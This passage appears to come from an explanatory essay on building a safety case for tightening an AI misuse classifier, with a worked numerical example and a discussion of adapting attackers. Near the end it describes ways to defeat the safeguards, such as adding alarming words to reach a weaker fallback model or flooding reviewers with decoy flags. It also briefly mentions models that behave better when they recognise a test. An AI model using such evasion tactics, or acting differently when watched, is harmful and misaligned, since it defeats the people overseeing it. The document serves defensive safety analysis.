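| 1. Stopping the newly stopped cases does less harm than letting them through | Run a sample, harmful and harmless, through the rest of the stack and through the route they take when stopped | The stopped cases do more harm in total |
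| 2. The other safeguards work as well as before | Plant harmful requests and measure the backlog at the full number of new flags | The other safeguards catch fewer harmful cases than at the old setting |
| 3. Harmful requests do not become numerous or skilful enough to cancel the gain | A staged rollout with a comparison group, and testers with time to adapt | Harmful answers fail to fall relative to the comparison group |
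| 4. Harm outside the stack does not grow enough to cancel the gain | Follow-up of refused users, and tests of the tools they might use instead | Refused users cause more harm elsewhere than the change prevents |
| 5. The safeguard still flags every harmful case it used to flag | Both settings applied to the same stored requests | A harmful case that only the old setting flags |

The proof applies only when its assumptions hold exactly, but a safety case can allow small departures from them as long as the total loss they cause is smaller than the gain from the change. The developer should therefore estimate the gain first and then subtract any losses.

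Claim 2 depends partly on what happens to flags that nobody resolves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for training runs and tool-using tests on its most capable models, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, an overloaded team causes delays rather than missed alerts. But staff who want to keep an expensive run going might dismiss alerts too quickly, so OpenAI would need to plant some true alerts and count how many staff dismiss. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

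### The claims applied to one change

Suppose the developer of the invented stack wants to move its classifier from the loose threshold to the tight one. A fallback model answers flagged requests, and reviewers later read the flags to find accounts to suspend. Before testing, the developer writes down that one harmful answer does as much harm as 1,000 serious mistakes in answers to harmless users. If it waited for the results, it could choose a ratio that favoured the change.

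It starts with claim 5, which is the easiest to check. The claim holds, since the classifier gives the same score every time it reads the same request, and at the tight threshold it flags every stored request that it flagged at the loose one.

For claim 1, the developer takes 2,000 test attacks and 10,000 harmless requests, all with scores between the two thresholds, and runs them through both routes.

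| Newly stopped requests | Through the main model and later safeguards | Through the fallback model | Effect of tightening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeed | 400 of 2,000 | 80 of 2,000 | 2.4 fewer harmful answers a day |
| Harmless requests with a serious mistake in the answer | 20 of 10,000 | 60 of 10,000 | 160 more mistakes a day |

The daily figures come from applying these rates to the 15 harmful and 39,996 harmless requests that the tight threshold newly stops. The 160 serious mistakes do as much harm as 0.16 harmful answers, so the net benefit is equivalent to preventing 2.24 harmful answers a day. Claim 1 holds, but it would fail if a harmful answer did less than about 67 times as much harm as a serious mistake.

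Claim 2 fails because, as in the earlier example of overloaded reviewers, a team that reads 12,000 flags a day in random order now finds about 20 harmful requests instead of 72. If suspending an account prevents 0.1 harmful answers on average, the drop leads to about 5 more harmful answers a day, which is more than twice the gain. The developer then has reviewers start with the highest scores and repeats the test. They again find at least 72, so the claim holds.

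The developer might have missed this failure in a small rollout. If it applied the tight threshold to fewer than about 5% of accounts, the total number of flags would stay below 12,000, and the reviewers would read them all. The developer has to test Claim 2 at full volume, for example by sending the reviewers stored flags.

For claim 3, the developer calculates how much the attackers' behaviour could change before the gain from tightening disappeared. If the success rates in the table apply to all harmful requests, 7.2 requests a day get harmful answers at the loose threshold and 4.8 at the tight one. After allowing for the additional mistakes, the gain disappears if the number of harmful requests rises from 100 to about 147 a day, for instance because blocked users retry.

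The developer then applies the tight threshold to a random half of its accounts for 30 days. It should expect 72 harmful answers in that half and 108 in the other, but investigators would find only some of them. If they found a quarter, they would count 18 and 27, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. A longer trial would give a clearer result, but the attacks might change in the meantime. The investigators must search both halves in the same way. If they relied on the classifier's flags, they would find more attacks in the half with the tight threshold because it has more flags.

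Claim 4 remains uncertain. The gain would disappear if more than about 15% of the people behind the 15 newly stopped harmful requests got equally harmful help from another model. The developer can't see how many people switch, so the case should record this as an open doubt. Losses under claims 3 and 4 also reduce the same gain of 2.24, so each could be tolerable alone but too large together.

Under OpenAI's dissent rule, someone from another team would now challenge the safety case. That person might question the figure of 1,000 mistakes per harmful answer, or ask whether the 2,000 test attacks resemble real ones. The developer could reasonably extend the change while it investigates, provided it has decided in advance which results would make it reverse the change.

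### Attackers adapt and pipes do not

One objection to borrowing a safety case from nuclear engineering is that it would give false confidence in an AI system. Reactor engineers can estimate how often a pipe breaks because pipes do not adapt to the plant's safeguards. An attacker, however, can search for a request that gets past every safeguard at once, even if those safeguards rarely missed the same requests in testing. The AI model may adapt too. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, since a model that behaves better during tests makes the results unreliable.

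The objection is right about frequencies, because the rate at which attackers find new techniques may change as soon as the safeguards do, whereas a reactor owner can use the average number of turbine failures per year. A safety case can instead state which attackers it covers. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, the nuclear industry defines the worst conditions a plant must withstand, and the financial sector uses "design basis threats" in a similar way. An AI developer could specify an attacker who knows about the fallback model, has two weeks to practise and makes 200 attempts at each task. The claims would then apply only to attackers no stronger than this one, and the developer would reassess the case if evidence of a stronger attacker emerged.

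Reactors and air traffic systems also depend on people who adapt. At Guam, for example, staff agreed to block nuisance warnings. Engineers in those fields still have to make an argument about how people will respond to a change. AI attackers would be just as adaptable if the developer made no structured argument, and the developer would find it harder to tell which of its assumptions they had broken.

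The objection damages claim 3 most, because that claim directly concerns what attackers do after the change. A rollout can show that they have not adapted yet, but not that they won't. It also weakens the evidence for three other claims:

- **Claim 1:** an attacker who learns that the fallback is easier to trick can add alarming words to a request in order to reach it, and a tighter threshold makes this easier.
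- **Claim 2:** an attacker can fill the review queue with decoys. In the worked example, 12,000 harmless requests a day with very high scores would keep reviewers from reaching a real attack with a lower score.
- **Claim 4:** an attacker can look for exactly the route that the developer forgot to list.

Claim 5 survives, because it depends only on the detector's scores and not on who wrote the request.

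A safety case that depends on claim 3 therefore needs a plan for when that claim stops being true. OpenAI's guidelines require developers to be ready to pause every affected training run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. For a deployed classifier, the developer could keep the old threshold ready to restore, and could repeat the tests for claims 1 to 3 whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack. It should also test the old threshold against that attack, because restoring it would be another change of threshold.
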